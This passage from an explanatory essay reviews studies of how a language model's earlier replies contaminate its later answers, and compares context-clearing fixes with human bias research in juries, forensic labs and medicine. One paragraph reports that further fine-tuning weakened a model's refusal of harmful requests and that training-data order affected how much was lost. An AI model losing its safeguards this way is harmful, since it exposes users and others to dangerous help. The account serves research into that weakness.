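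(The published counts add up to 103, one short of the total.)

Some of the clearest examples come from Qwen3, one of the other models in the study. A user asked how to call a function inside another function, got a tutorial, and then wrote "Reflect on your response". Qwen3 produced another tutorial on the same subject. In another conversation, it wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators. The user then asked for an abstract based on a new text that didn't mention either book, but Qwen3 included them again.

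Huang and colleagues' main example of code carryover comes from GPT-5.2. It involves UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for drawing complicated data as a flat map on which similar items are close together. A user had a table of items with yes-or-no labels and asked for a function to plot it with UMAP. GPT-5.2 wrote one that compared items by their Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (labels that both items have / labels that at least one item has)

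If one item has labels *a*, *b* and *c* and the other has *b*, *c* and *d*, they share two of the four labels, so the distance is 0.5. This is a sensible measure for yes-or-no data.

The user later wrote "Use TSNE instead". With the UMAP function in its context, GPT-5.2 wrote a t-SNE function that also used Jaccard distance. With its earlier replies removed, it wrote one that used the default distance measure. According to Huang and colleagues, the t-SNE routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, can't use Jaccard distance, so the first version had a bug. A model judge scored the first version 3 out of 10 and the second 8.

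This example may not be contamination. The data had not changed, so Jaccard distance was still a reasonable way to compare the items, and the routine has a setting for the distance measure. GPT-5.2 had also adjusted another setting to suit that choice. If the library accepts Jaccard distance there, the model kept a good decision from its earlier work that the higher-scoring version lost.

The case shows that the 14.3% estimate depends heavily on the model that does the flagging. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported an average confidence of only about 75% in the cases it flagged. Huang and colleagues checked some of those cases by hand, which can expose false alarms but not contamination that Haiku missed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that a model reviewing a conversation can also adopt the mistakes it is supposed to find. The true rate could therefore be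 higher or lower than 14.3%.

A repeated error may also have a cause other than contamination. If the error about *The Bell Jar* comes from Qwen3's weights, the model might make it again in a new session. Contamination is defined by comparing responses with and without the earlier replies, but Haiku had only the responses produced with them.

### Replacing the replies with filler

Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for the three most common types, which account for 96 of the flagged responses. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. The filler was random Python code for the code cases and Wikipedia passages for the others. GPT-5.2 then responded again, and Haiku flagged none of the 96 new responses.

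GPT-5.2 seems to have treated the filler as its own writing. In one response it apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

Huang and colleagues conclude that contamination comes from the content of the replies, not the length of the context. But they compared the new responses only with the original flagged ones. A fair test would also rerun GPT-5.2 on the same 96 messages with the original history. Some of the flags would disappear by chance, because GPT-5.2's answers vary from run to run and Haiku's judgements may too.

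Chance is unlikely to explain a result of 0 out of 96, though. Suppose each case had only a 5% probability of being flagged again. If the cases were independent, the probability that all of them would clear is

0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 0.007

So replacing the replies almost certainly made a difference, but without the extra control we can't tell how large it was. If half the flags would have disappeared anyway, for example, the filler removed only the other half.

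The way Haiku judged the responses is a bigger problem. It looked for errors, assumptions or habits carried over from the model's earlier replies. Once those replies are replaced with random Wikipedia articles, they no longer contain the old error. The irrelevant text could make a response much worse, and the response would still count as free of contamination. The test therefore confirms that the model needs to see an error to copy it, but gives little evidence about how much length matters.

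To measure the effect of length, the researchers would have to compare the accuracy of responses with filler to that of responses with no earlier replies at all. They would probably find some loss, since accuracy also fell when Lee and colleagues added random conversations and when Sinha and colleagues lengthened error-free histories. A long conversation can therefore reduce accuracy through both its length and its content.

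### Removing one passage at a time

A more direct test is to delete a single passage from the model's replies and see whether its final answer improves. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports this for 111 passages of prose and code from 30 of the split-instruction conversations. The researchers generated the final reply repeatedly with each passage in place and repeatedly without it, keeping everything else identical, and measured

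effect = accuracy without the passage − accuracy with it

The effect is positive when a passage is harmful. This method has an important advantage over Huang and colleagues' survey, because it measures whether answers are correct and doesn't need a model to judge what caused an error.

The researchers first tried the method on passages they had planted. Removing a meaningless passage made no significant difference. Removing a false one raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, and removing one that contained the full instructions and the correct answer lowered it by 45.

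The passages the models had written themselves had an average effect of only 2 points. The effects had a standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 12.5 expected from random variation. Sixteen passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, while chance would produce about nine. The paper concludes that a minority of passages cause the harm and the average passage has no effect.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 16 passages include some that helped the model, and more than half of them could be there by chance. An average near zero doesn't show that most passages have no effect, because harmful and helpful ones cancel out.

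The spread of the effects doesn't settle the matter either. Since variances add, the real differences between passages have a standard deviation of about

√(15.5² − 12.5²) ≈ 9 points

A few passages with large effects could produce that figure, but so could many passages with modest ones.

Removing one passage at a time may also miss errors that the model has repeated. Suppose it has written three drafts of a database query that all use the wrong table. If the researchers delete one draft, the model can still copy the mistake from the other two. Each draft then looks harmless, although together they may have caused the wrong answer. This could help explain why removing a single passage had so little effect on average, even though deleting all of GPT-5.4-mini's replies raised its score on the database problems by 13 points.

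### Transcripts and memories

Huang and colleagues mention the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compares a conversation to a game. Each remark depends on the current score and changes it. The score includes what the speakers take for granted. People rarely have a transcript to reread, so they remember roughly what someone said and forget most of the exact words. A language model normally works from the full text of the conversation each time it replies.

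Forgetting protects people from some kinds of contamination. A programmer who switches from UMAP to t-SNE may not remember every setting in her old function, so she has to think about the settings again. (If she opens the old file and edits it, she can carry over a mistake just as the model can.)

But people may remember the wrong part. Someone who works out that Jay needs 3 hours may remember the answer and forget the numbers behind it. When she hears about the melting, she can't redo the calculation without asking for the numbers again, and she may just add a bit to her first answer. People also often keep relying on information after hearing and accepting a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

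This doesn't explain the model's error, because the speed and the target are still in its context in the user's own words. The model could work out the answer again from the beginning, and it usually gets it right in a new session with the same facts in one prompt. Laban and Hayashi didn't give their split instructions to people, so we don't know whether people's performance would drop more or less than the models' did.

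## What clearing the context restores and what it destroys

A user who sees that the model is stuck on "3 hours" for Jay's snowballs can deal with it in four ways. She can tell the model to ignore its earlier answer, replace the conversation with a summary, delete the model's replies and keep her own messages (assistant omission), or delete everything. When she then mentions the melting, the model has very different material to work with:

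| Intervention | What the context contains |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore its answer | The speed, the target, the melting rate, "3 hours" and an instruction to disregard it |
| Summarise the conversation | The melting rate and whatever the summary kept, possibly including "3 hours" |
| Delete the model's replies | The speed, the target and the melting rate |
| Delete everything earlier | The melting rate |

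Omitting the assistant's earlier responses is clearly the best choice here, but it would be one of the worst if she wanted the model to shorten a letter it had just written.

### Telling a model, or a jury, to disregard something

Telling a model to ignore something adds text to the context without removing any. Lou and Sun found that such instructions weren't enough to stop anchoring, and *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) suggests why. It used misleading sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, but has to give up that reading at "ran". Ding gave open models a sentence like this, followed by the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed". The models became more likely to treat the next noun as the thing being washed. On average, the effect was about three quarters as large as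 after a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer.

People do something similar. In a 2006 experiment that Ding cites, participants completed such fragments with an object 33.6% of the time after a misleading sentence, and 29.1% of the time after a version with a comma that prevented the misreading.

In the models, the effect comes from reading in one direction. A model computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and doesn't change them afterwards. When Ding replaced those activations in models with 32 and 70 billion weights, almost all of the effect disappeared. Ding also tested plain statements that a later sentence corrected. The old value still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models, although mostly through the text that came after the statement. These effects are shifts in probability, so a model can still give the corrected value when asked.

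To follow an instruction to ignore something, a model may also need to identify what is influencing it. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a test of this ability. The test is to remove one word at a time from the prompt, measure how much the probability of the model's response changes, and ask the model whether removing that word would make a difference. If the probability changes but the model answers no, it has misjudged its dependence on the word.

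Courts have relied on such instructions for much longer. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge tells them to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. The evidence still shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, although jurors complied better if the judge explained the ruling.

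Whether jurors disregard inadmissible evidence also depends on why the judge excluded it. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, Kassin and Sommers (1997) had mock jurors read about a murder trial that included a wiretapped confession. If the judge excluded the recording because it was barely audible, they convicted about as often as people who had never heard of it, but they convicted more often if he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. So they could disregard evidence when they had reason to think it was worthless. An illegally recorded confession is still a sign of guilt, so a juror who uses it breaks a rule of the trial but isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

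That defence doesn't apply when the information is false. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less if the correction came with another cause for the fire, such as arson.

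Misinformation usually has little lasting effect on people's beliefs once it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, after corrections, the average correlation between the misinformation and people's later beliefs was about 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that warning people about the effect in advance reduced it but did not eliminate it. A person can't do much more than that, but a model's user can delete the false report from the context.

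### Deleting the model's replies

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports what happened when the researchers deleted the replies of three models on two very different kinds of task:

| Model | Split instructions, full context | Split instructions, replies deleted | Tool use, full context | Tool use, replies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 74.5% | 68.4% | 0% |
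| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4% | 68.2% | 78.9% | 0% |

The first two columns of scores are averages over mathematics, programming, database queries and function calls. In these conversations, the models took over from GPT-5.2 on problems it had often failed. GPT-5.4's gain of 14 points therefore shows how much deletion can recover once a conversation has gone wrong. Deletion probably helps less in an average conversation.

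In the tool-use test, the model plays a customer service agent who has to fix a fault on someone's phone line. It runs diagnostic checks, and the results appear only on the model's side of the conversation. With that side deleted, the model had no record of the checks, so it repeated them until it reached the step limit. Of 171 runs across the three models, one crashed and the rest failed.

The difference depends on where the necessary information is. A turn is self-contained if the user's messages hold everything the model needs for a correct reply. It is referential if the model also needs something that exists only in its own earlier replies, such as the draft that "sharpen sentence 2" refers to. The tool-use tasks, which the paper calls stateful, are an extreme case because the replies hold the only record of what the model has found out about the phone line. Split-instruction tasks are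 self-contained by design because the user supplies every piece of the instruction.

Both results are therefore close to the limits of what deletion can do. Suppose a fraction *r* of turns are referential, and deletion gains *g* points on self-contained turns and loses *l* points on referential ones. It helps on average if

(1 − *r*) × *g* > *r* × *l*, or *r* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

With GPT-5.4's figures, *g* is 14.1 and *l* is 68.4, so deletion would do more harm than good if over 17% of turns resembled the tool-use tasks. In ordinary chat the loss is usually much smaller, because the model can often write a passable new draft. On a third test, in which simulated users made vague requests and the model asked follow-up questions, deletion changed the three models' scores by 0 to 5 points, or at most two problems in 40.

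Losing access to even one passage can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Lost with a Map* (2026) studied dialogues in which a model had to use a detail given earlier. Preventing later tokens from drawing on the passage that introduced the detail reduced accuracy from 47–61% to 20–24% across eight models. Blocking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

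Deleting a passage can also fail to remove the information in it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions that she lives in Paris and later wants the model to forget it. Software can delete her message, but the model may have used the information in its fourth message, which then influenced its eighth. The user's own messages can also retain information from the model's replies. If the model writes "3 hours" and she responds "OK, so it'll be mid-afternoon, but two of them melt every 15 minutes", assistant omission leaves "mid-afternoon" in the context.

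### Real conversations

Huang and colleagues used 350 real conversations between people and chatbots to test how much of a conversation a model normally needs. Four models replied to the same messages with the full history and with four shortened versions of it. One version replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. The others kept only the last exchange, only the user's messages, or only the latest message. GPT-5 then compared each reply written from a shortened history with the one written from the full history, judging which was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

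| What the model saw | Comparable or better at staying on topic | Comparable or better in quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 4 of 4 models | 3 of 4 |
| Last exchange and latest message | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Latest message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" here includes cases where the shorter history performed clearly worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than 10 percentage points. Deleting the entire history never met even this generous standard.

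That is unsurprising, because most messages in a conversation follow up on something. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on a reply, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% were follow-ups without specific feedback, such as "Reflect on your response". The share of self-contained turns in the broader sense used above must be higher than 36.4%, because many follow-ups need only the user's earlier messages. For example, someone planning a storage system at home responded to the model's design with a numbered list of what he actually needed, and a model could do well by starting again from that list.

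Deleting replies did relatively badly in the table, but most of the replies in these histories came from other chatbots. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies, two of the four models did better with those replies deleted. This fits the idea that models rely too much on their own words in particular, though the histories also differed in other ways.

The summaries seem to work by dropping details that the model would otherwise reuse. One user asked for a function that divides a table of texts into segments. Three messages later, the user asked for a different function that works on a single text. With the full history, the model copied the structure of its first function and never wrote the one the user wanted. It wrote the right function when a one-sentence summary replaced the old code. Across the four models, summaries also made the typical reply about 25% shorter.

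GPT-5 read the reasoning traces of three of the models as well as their answers, so it may have marked those models down for rambling that a user would never see. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the final answers and got broadly similar results, but report this only for the version that deleted the replies. One of the researchers also judged 80 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74.

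### When a summary preserves the mistake

Summaries did worse in a later test that counted correct answers. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a summariser that had to preserve a conversation's content faithfully. On the 107 database problems with split instructions, GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1% with the full history and 53.3% with the summaries. A repeat gave 47.7%, and so did a version that used twice as many model calls. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the summaries may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

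The researchers checked 340 of these summaries, and none pointed out an error by the model. This is unsurprising, because they had removed the instruction to look for errors. If the model has misunderstood the question, a faithful summary will include the misunderstanding, often stated more confidently than in the original.

These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' success with summaries. A summary like "the assistant wrote a function that divides the texts" leaves out the code and any faults in it, while "the assistant worked out that Jay needs 3 hours" keeps the mistake and leaves out the calculation that would reveal it. Real conversations often change subject, which makes old details mostly a distraction. In the database problems the subject stays the same, and a good summary should mention the model's wrong idea of the task. The studies also used different measures, and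 a judge can prefer a shorter, more focused reply that is still wrong. Neither study tested its summaries on the other's problems, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Many products summarise a conversation only when it gets long, which may be too late. The researchers also rebuilt MT-OSC, a published method that condenses the history in the background. At its standard setting, it changed the context in only 6 of the 107 database conversations, because the others were too short. When the researchers made it act sooner, the score fell to 47.7%.

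### Contamination spreads to the reviewer

The same researchers propose rebuilding the context instead. A separate model call, the "analyser", reads only the user's messages and writes a full description of the task. It then compares the conversation with this description and lists what the model got right and wrong. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the task description, the list of correct work and the user's latest message.

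On the database problems, this method raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 56.1% to 75.7%, compared with 69.2% for deleting its replies. On 100 programming problems, it raised the score from 83% to 92%. In the tool-use test, GPT-5.4 scored 57.9% with a more cautious version of the method, compared with 0% with deletion and 68.4% with the full context. No version of the method beat the full context on that test.

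The order of the analyser's two steps turned out to be essential. In one experiment, the researchers let it see the model's replies while it wrote the task description. They then added its analysis to the conversation and had GPT-5-mini write the final answer again:

| What the analyser saw when describing the task | Mathematics | Programming | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
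| User's messages and model's replies | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No analysis | 60% | 16% | 4% |

The paper calls contamination "contagious" because an analyser meant to find the model's mistakes adopted them. It also suggests, on weaker evidence, that a contaminated analysis can be worse than none. Each figure comes from one trial on about 20 problems, so the mathematics scores of 40% and 60% represent about 8 and 12 correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop from 80% to 40% is harder to dismiss, especially because programming and database problems show the same pattern.

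The mathematics result is also the least convincing of the three. In a related experiment, 47% of the analyses of mathematics problems already contained the answer, and the method gave no benefit on the rest. Some of the 80% may therefore come from the analyser solving the problem. At most 1% of the programming and database analyses contained the answer.

Telling the analyser to disregard the replies did not solve the problem. The researchers had it list where each requirement came from, treat anything that came from the model as a guess, and base its description only on what the user had said. On another set of problems, 40% of answers were correct in mathematics, 13% in programming and 31% on databases with this method, compared with 80%, 40% and 54% when the replies were hidden. Each group had only about 7 to 13 problems, so the sizes of these gaps are very uncertain, but hiding the replies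 did better in all three.

### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. Laboratories often receive a stain from a crime scene together with a suspect's sample, and the stain may contain DNA from several people in amounts too small to read clearly. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see it in the ambiguous parts. Krane and colleagues (2008) proposed sequential unmasking, in which the analyst interprets the stain and records the conclusions before seeing the suspect's profile. Similarly, the analyser in the last experiment has to commit to a description of the task before it receives the model's interpretation of it.

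An experiment on forensic experts shows why the order might matter. In a rape case, DNA analysts who knew that another suspect was testifying against the defendant concluded that the defendant could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. For *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave the same evidence to 17 other analysts without that background. Twelve excluded the defendant, four found the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original finding.

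Those were different people, who may have differed in more than what they knew. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) came closer to restarting the same person. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, they gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to be a match years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints, and were told that they came from a notorious case in which the FBI had identified the wrong man. Three of the five now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the match. Some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had only five experts and no comparison group that looked again without the misleading story.

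Both studies are evidence that irrelevant background can affect experts, but they don't test whether laboratories that use sequential unmasking make fewer mistakes. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile can't reinterpret the stain without that knowledge, whereas a model could do so in a new session.

### Reviewing work in a new session

Programmers who ask for a review in a fresh session are relying on this ability. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the practice on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. One program for counting working days, for example, included Saturdays. The same model then reviewed each piece under four conditions.

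Song scored the reviews with a measure called F1. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer who reports four problems, two of which are among the five planted errors, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%. Listing dozens of doubtful problems raises recall but lowers precision, so it doesn't pay. The averages in Song's experiment were:

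| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

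The first version of the paper reported that reviewing in a new session beat all three alternatives. Its tests used only the first of three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. When the runs are averaged, the new session's advantage over a second review in the same session is statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but its advantage over a single review in the same session is not (*p* = 0.26). The advantage over the second review comes from the first two runs. In the third, the new session scored 23.7% and the second review scored 23.9%.

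The corrected version also leaves out the third run of single same-session reviews. While reusing the data, Song discovered that 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the results files. They might be real reviews that someone pasted into the script, or text that was never a review, and no raw output survives to show which. The run had an unusually low F1 of 19.4%. The claim most users care about, that a new session does better than a single review in the same session, is statistically significant only with this run included (*p* = 0.043).

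The records for the remaining runs are unverified as well. Song is the only author, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the work, the planted errors and the reviews, and Claude Code helped write the analysis and the text. Song discloses all of this, along with the mistakes in the first version.

The surviving comparison has problems too. Reviews in the same session were in Korean and those in a new session were in English, which may have affected their quality. The scoring compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. The model may also have left out of its second review some errors it had already reported in the first, which would be sensible but would lower the score.

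So if someone wants a second review, these results give some reason to get it in a new session. They give little reason to think that one review in a new session is better than one in the old session. A reviewer in a new session loses the reasoning that might have misled it, but also loses information about what the work was supposed to do. (Giving back the original request did not help in this experiment, for reasons that Song can only guess at.)

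A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), used the same 30 pieces of work to test reviewers from other companies. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer.

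Finding errors isn't enough to make a review useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers flagged more errors than any other reviewer, but the final answers were not significantly more accurate. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair. A reviewer from a different family of models made 2.3 rejections per useful repair and was the only one to improve accuracy significantly. The self-reviewing model's wrong rejections did little harm, because it usually stuck to its correct answer when asked to revise it.

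### Who chooses what goes into the new context

Someone has to decide what the model sees after a restart. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a programmer who has spent 12 exchanges trying to speed up a Python data-processing program. She is now considering rewriting the slowest parts in another language, Rust. If she asks in the same conversation, the model may stay attached to Python. If she starts a new one, she may forget something important when she has to explain again that the files are 10 gigabytes, that the job takes 45 minutes and must finish within an hour, and what she has already tried.

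One proposed solution, borrowed from software development, is to branch the conversation. The programmer saves it at a chosen point and opens a branch from there, so the discussion of Rust never enters the original. In 30 scenarios with deliberately distracting detours, branching reduced the average context from 31 messages to 13 and improved the quality of the replies by 2.5%. That is a small gain for a test designed to show the benefit. A branch also includes everything before the chosen point, so it only helps if the programmer knows roughly where the conversation went wrong.

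If software rebuilds the context, she doesn't have to rely on her memory, but the software still has to choose what to keep. The analyser sees the model's replies when it lists the correct work, so an error it misses can enter the new context labelled as correct. The researchers tested this by planting one true and one false statement in each of 126 conversations. Rebuilding removed the false statement 97.6% of the time, but it also removed most of the true ones. It protects the new context mainly by discarding nearly everything the model wrote, which is safe only if the user's messages are enough to do the task.

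A user who writes the new prompt herself can bring the old conclusion with her even if every word of the prompt is true. Suppose a case has ten independent findings. Five favour a seizure and five favour a heart problem, and each doubles the odds of the explanation it favours. Starting from even odds, all ten together leave the odds at 1:1. But she has spent an hour discussing a seizure, so she remembers all five findings that favour it and only two of the others. The new session sees odds of

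2⁵ / 2² = 8, or 8:1

A model that weighed this evidence perfectly would give a seizure a probability of 89%. Its answer would also seem to confirm her view independently, because the earlier conversation was not in its context.

In some forensic laboratories, a case manager who knows the whole story decides what the analyst needs to see and when. This protects the analyst, but the case manager can still leave out something the analyst needs. A model's user can reduce the problem by pasting in the original notes instead of describing them herself, and by withholding her theory until the model has answered. The notes also reflect someone's choices, but whoever wrote them had not read the conversation.

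## Biases that remain when the context is empty

Even if the user avoids these mistakes and pastes only the original notes into a new session, any bias in the model's weights remains.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a chatbot on a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should respond. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested which stage has more influence on cognitive biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the examples that developers had used to fine-tune each one. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on each set of examples, a design they call cross-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the same examples should have similar biases if biases come from fine-tuning, while copies of the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

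The researchers fine-tuned each of the four combinations three times and measured 32 biases. Each score compares a neutral question with a version meant to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral version asks how much the model would allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether it would allocate more than 74%. This gave every fine-tuned model a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart the lists were:

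| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with the same pretraining had noticeably more similar biases, while sharing fine-tuning examples made little difference. Versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

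The groups still overlap a lot. "Pretraining" here also includes every other difference between OLMo and T5, such as size and architecture, so the experiment can't show that the training text caused the biases. Fine-tuning also had a larger effect than the table suggests. On a test of whether models judge valid arguments by how believable their conclusions are, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. Pretraining may determine the direction of a bias, while fine-tuning makes it appear. This distinction matters to developers who want to remove a bias, but clearing the context removes neither influence.

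### The order of training data

Training is also path-dependent, because the order of the data can affect the final weights. Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at 4. A training step on text 1 moves it halfway to 0, and a step on text 2 moves it halfway to 10. If text 1 comes first, the weight goes from 4 to 2 and then to 6. If text 2 comes first, it goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3.5. Order mattered in the same way for the person in the earlier example who moved halfway towards each opinion she heard.

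Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, studies the general case. For small steps, the difference between the two sets of final weights is

*θ*₁₂ − *θ*₂₁ ≈ *η*² (*H*₂*g*₁ − *H*₁*g*₂)

where *η* is the step size, *g* is the gradient (how quickly the error on a text rises as the weights change), and *H* is how the gradient itself changes with the weights. In the example *η* is ½, both values of *H* are 1, *g*₁ is 4 and *g*₂ is −6. The difference is ¼ × 10 = 2.5, which matches 6 − 3.5.

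Sweeney trained four language models for one step on each of two sources, in both orders. A formula applied to the two resulting sets of weights correctly identified which order had produced each set in 92% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. The trace of the order fades with further training.

A trace in a model's weights does not necessarily affect its judgement. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell people in the first set from people in the last more than 90% of the time. After 30 more passes through all the facts mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%. The model had kept some record of when it learned each fact, but the experiment provides no evidence that this biased its answers.

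Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that the order of a model's training data affected how much later training weakened its refusal of harmful requests. They took a partly trained model with one billion weights and trained two copies on the same two collections, filtered web text and text about safety, in opposite orders. Both copies then went through identical further training, which made them less likely to refuse. On three tests of refusal, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 percentage points, while the other lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7.

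This is a clear case of path dependence in training, but it probably doesn't matter much for large models. Each collection was about 1% as long as all the text the model had been trained on before. In a related experiment, ending pretraining with safety text instead of web text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points. When the model had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, the benefit shrank to about 0.5 points.

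The order of whole training stages may matter more than the order of examples within a stage. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model but cause a later stage, in which the model learns from a teacher model, to do harm. The repeated runs by Itzhak and colleagues used different random orders of examples. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between runs than scores on a knowledge test, although some biases changed a lot.

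Every restart returns the model to the state it was in at the end of training, whatever training order the developers chose. Only the developers can try a different order, by training the model again.

### Biases in a single fresh prompt

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of biases in fresh prompts, where no earlier conversation can influence the answers. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The share of answers that fitted the bias being tested ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

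Some biased answers are plainly mistakes. In one framing question, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time, so the second is the worse choice and only sounds better. Gemma-2-9B gave the biased answer to 84% of the framing questions, GPT-4.1 to 19% and o4-mini to 6%.

Other questions penalise reasonable answers. One question is whether Benjamin, who has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who is formally dressed, is more likely to be a photographer. Only "It could be either" counts as unbiased. But clothes are evidence about someone's job, and under Bayes' rule the model should use even weak evidence. Questions of this type had some of the worst scores. GPT-4.1 gave the "biased" answer to 47% of them, but to fewer than 1% of the questions about confirmation bias. The overall percentages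 therefore mix real errors with answers that a careful person might give.

The scoring also favours models that fail to answer. Knipper and colleagues count the share of responses that are biased, so a response unrelated to any of the options improves a model's score.

They also varied how much detail the prompt contained. Fuller prompts explained the situation, broke the task into parts and asked for an objective answer. Biased answers fell from 28% with the shortest prompts to 13% with more detailed ones for availability bias, which means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. But they rose from 33% to 48% for overattribution, which means blaming people's behaviour on their character and overlooking their circumstances. Writing a more careful prompt for a new session may therefore reduce one bias and make another worse.

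### Models and doctors

Knipper and colleagues report no results for people, but Wang and Redelmeier (2024) compared models with clinicians in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on clinical cases built around ten biases, and compared the models' recommendations with those of clinicians in earlier research and with strict rules of rational choice. The models' recommendations differed significantly from the clinicians', and they concluded that the models were prone to human-like biases.

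Comparing the models with rational choice is more informative than comparing them with doctors, because a model that differs from doctors could be more or less biased than they are. The experiment may also have encouraged the models to make human mistakes. Its system prompts told them to respond as clinicians, and a model that imitates a doctor well will imitate some of the doctor's errors.

Models from the same period did better than doctors on other tests. NEJM Clinician (2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on six complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only standard resources. Having GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' scores, but GPT-4 on its own scored higher than both groups. Perhaps the physicians gave its suggestions too little weight once they had a diagnosis in mind, but we can't tell from the scores alone. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians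 in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that GPT-4 also outperformed doctors at two hospitals on a measure of clinical reasoning, although it was "just plain wrong" significantly more often.

These results are compatible, because a total score depends on knowledge and thoroughness as well as freedom from bias. A model that knows more than the doctors can outscore them and still be more easily swayed by the way a case is worded. Both models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

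### Averaging many restarts

A user who suspects that one fresh answer is unreliable can ask the same question in a hundred new sessions and average the answers. Averaging helps less the more often the answers contain the same errors.

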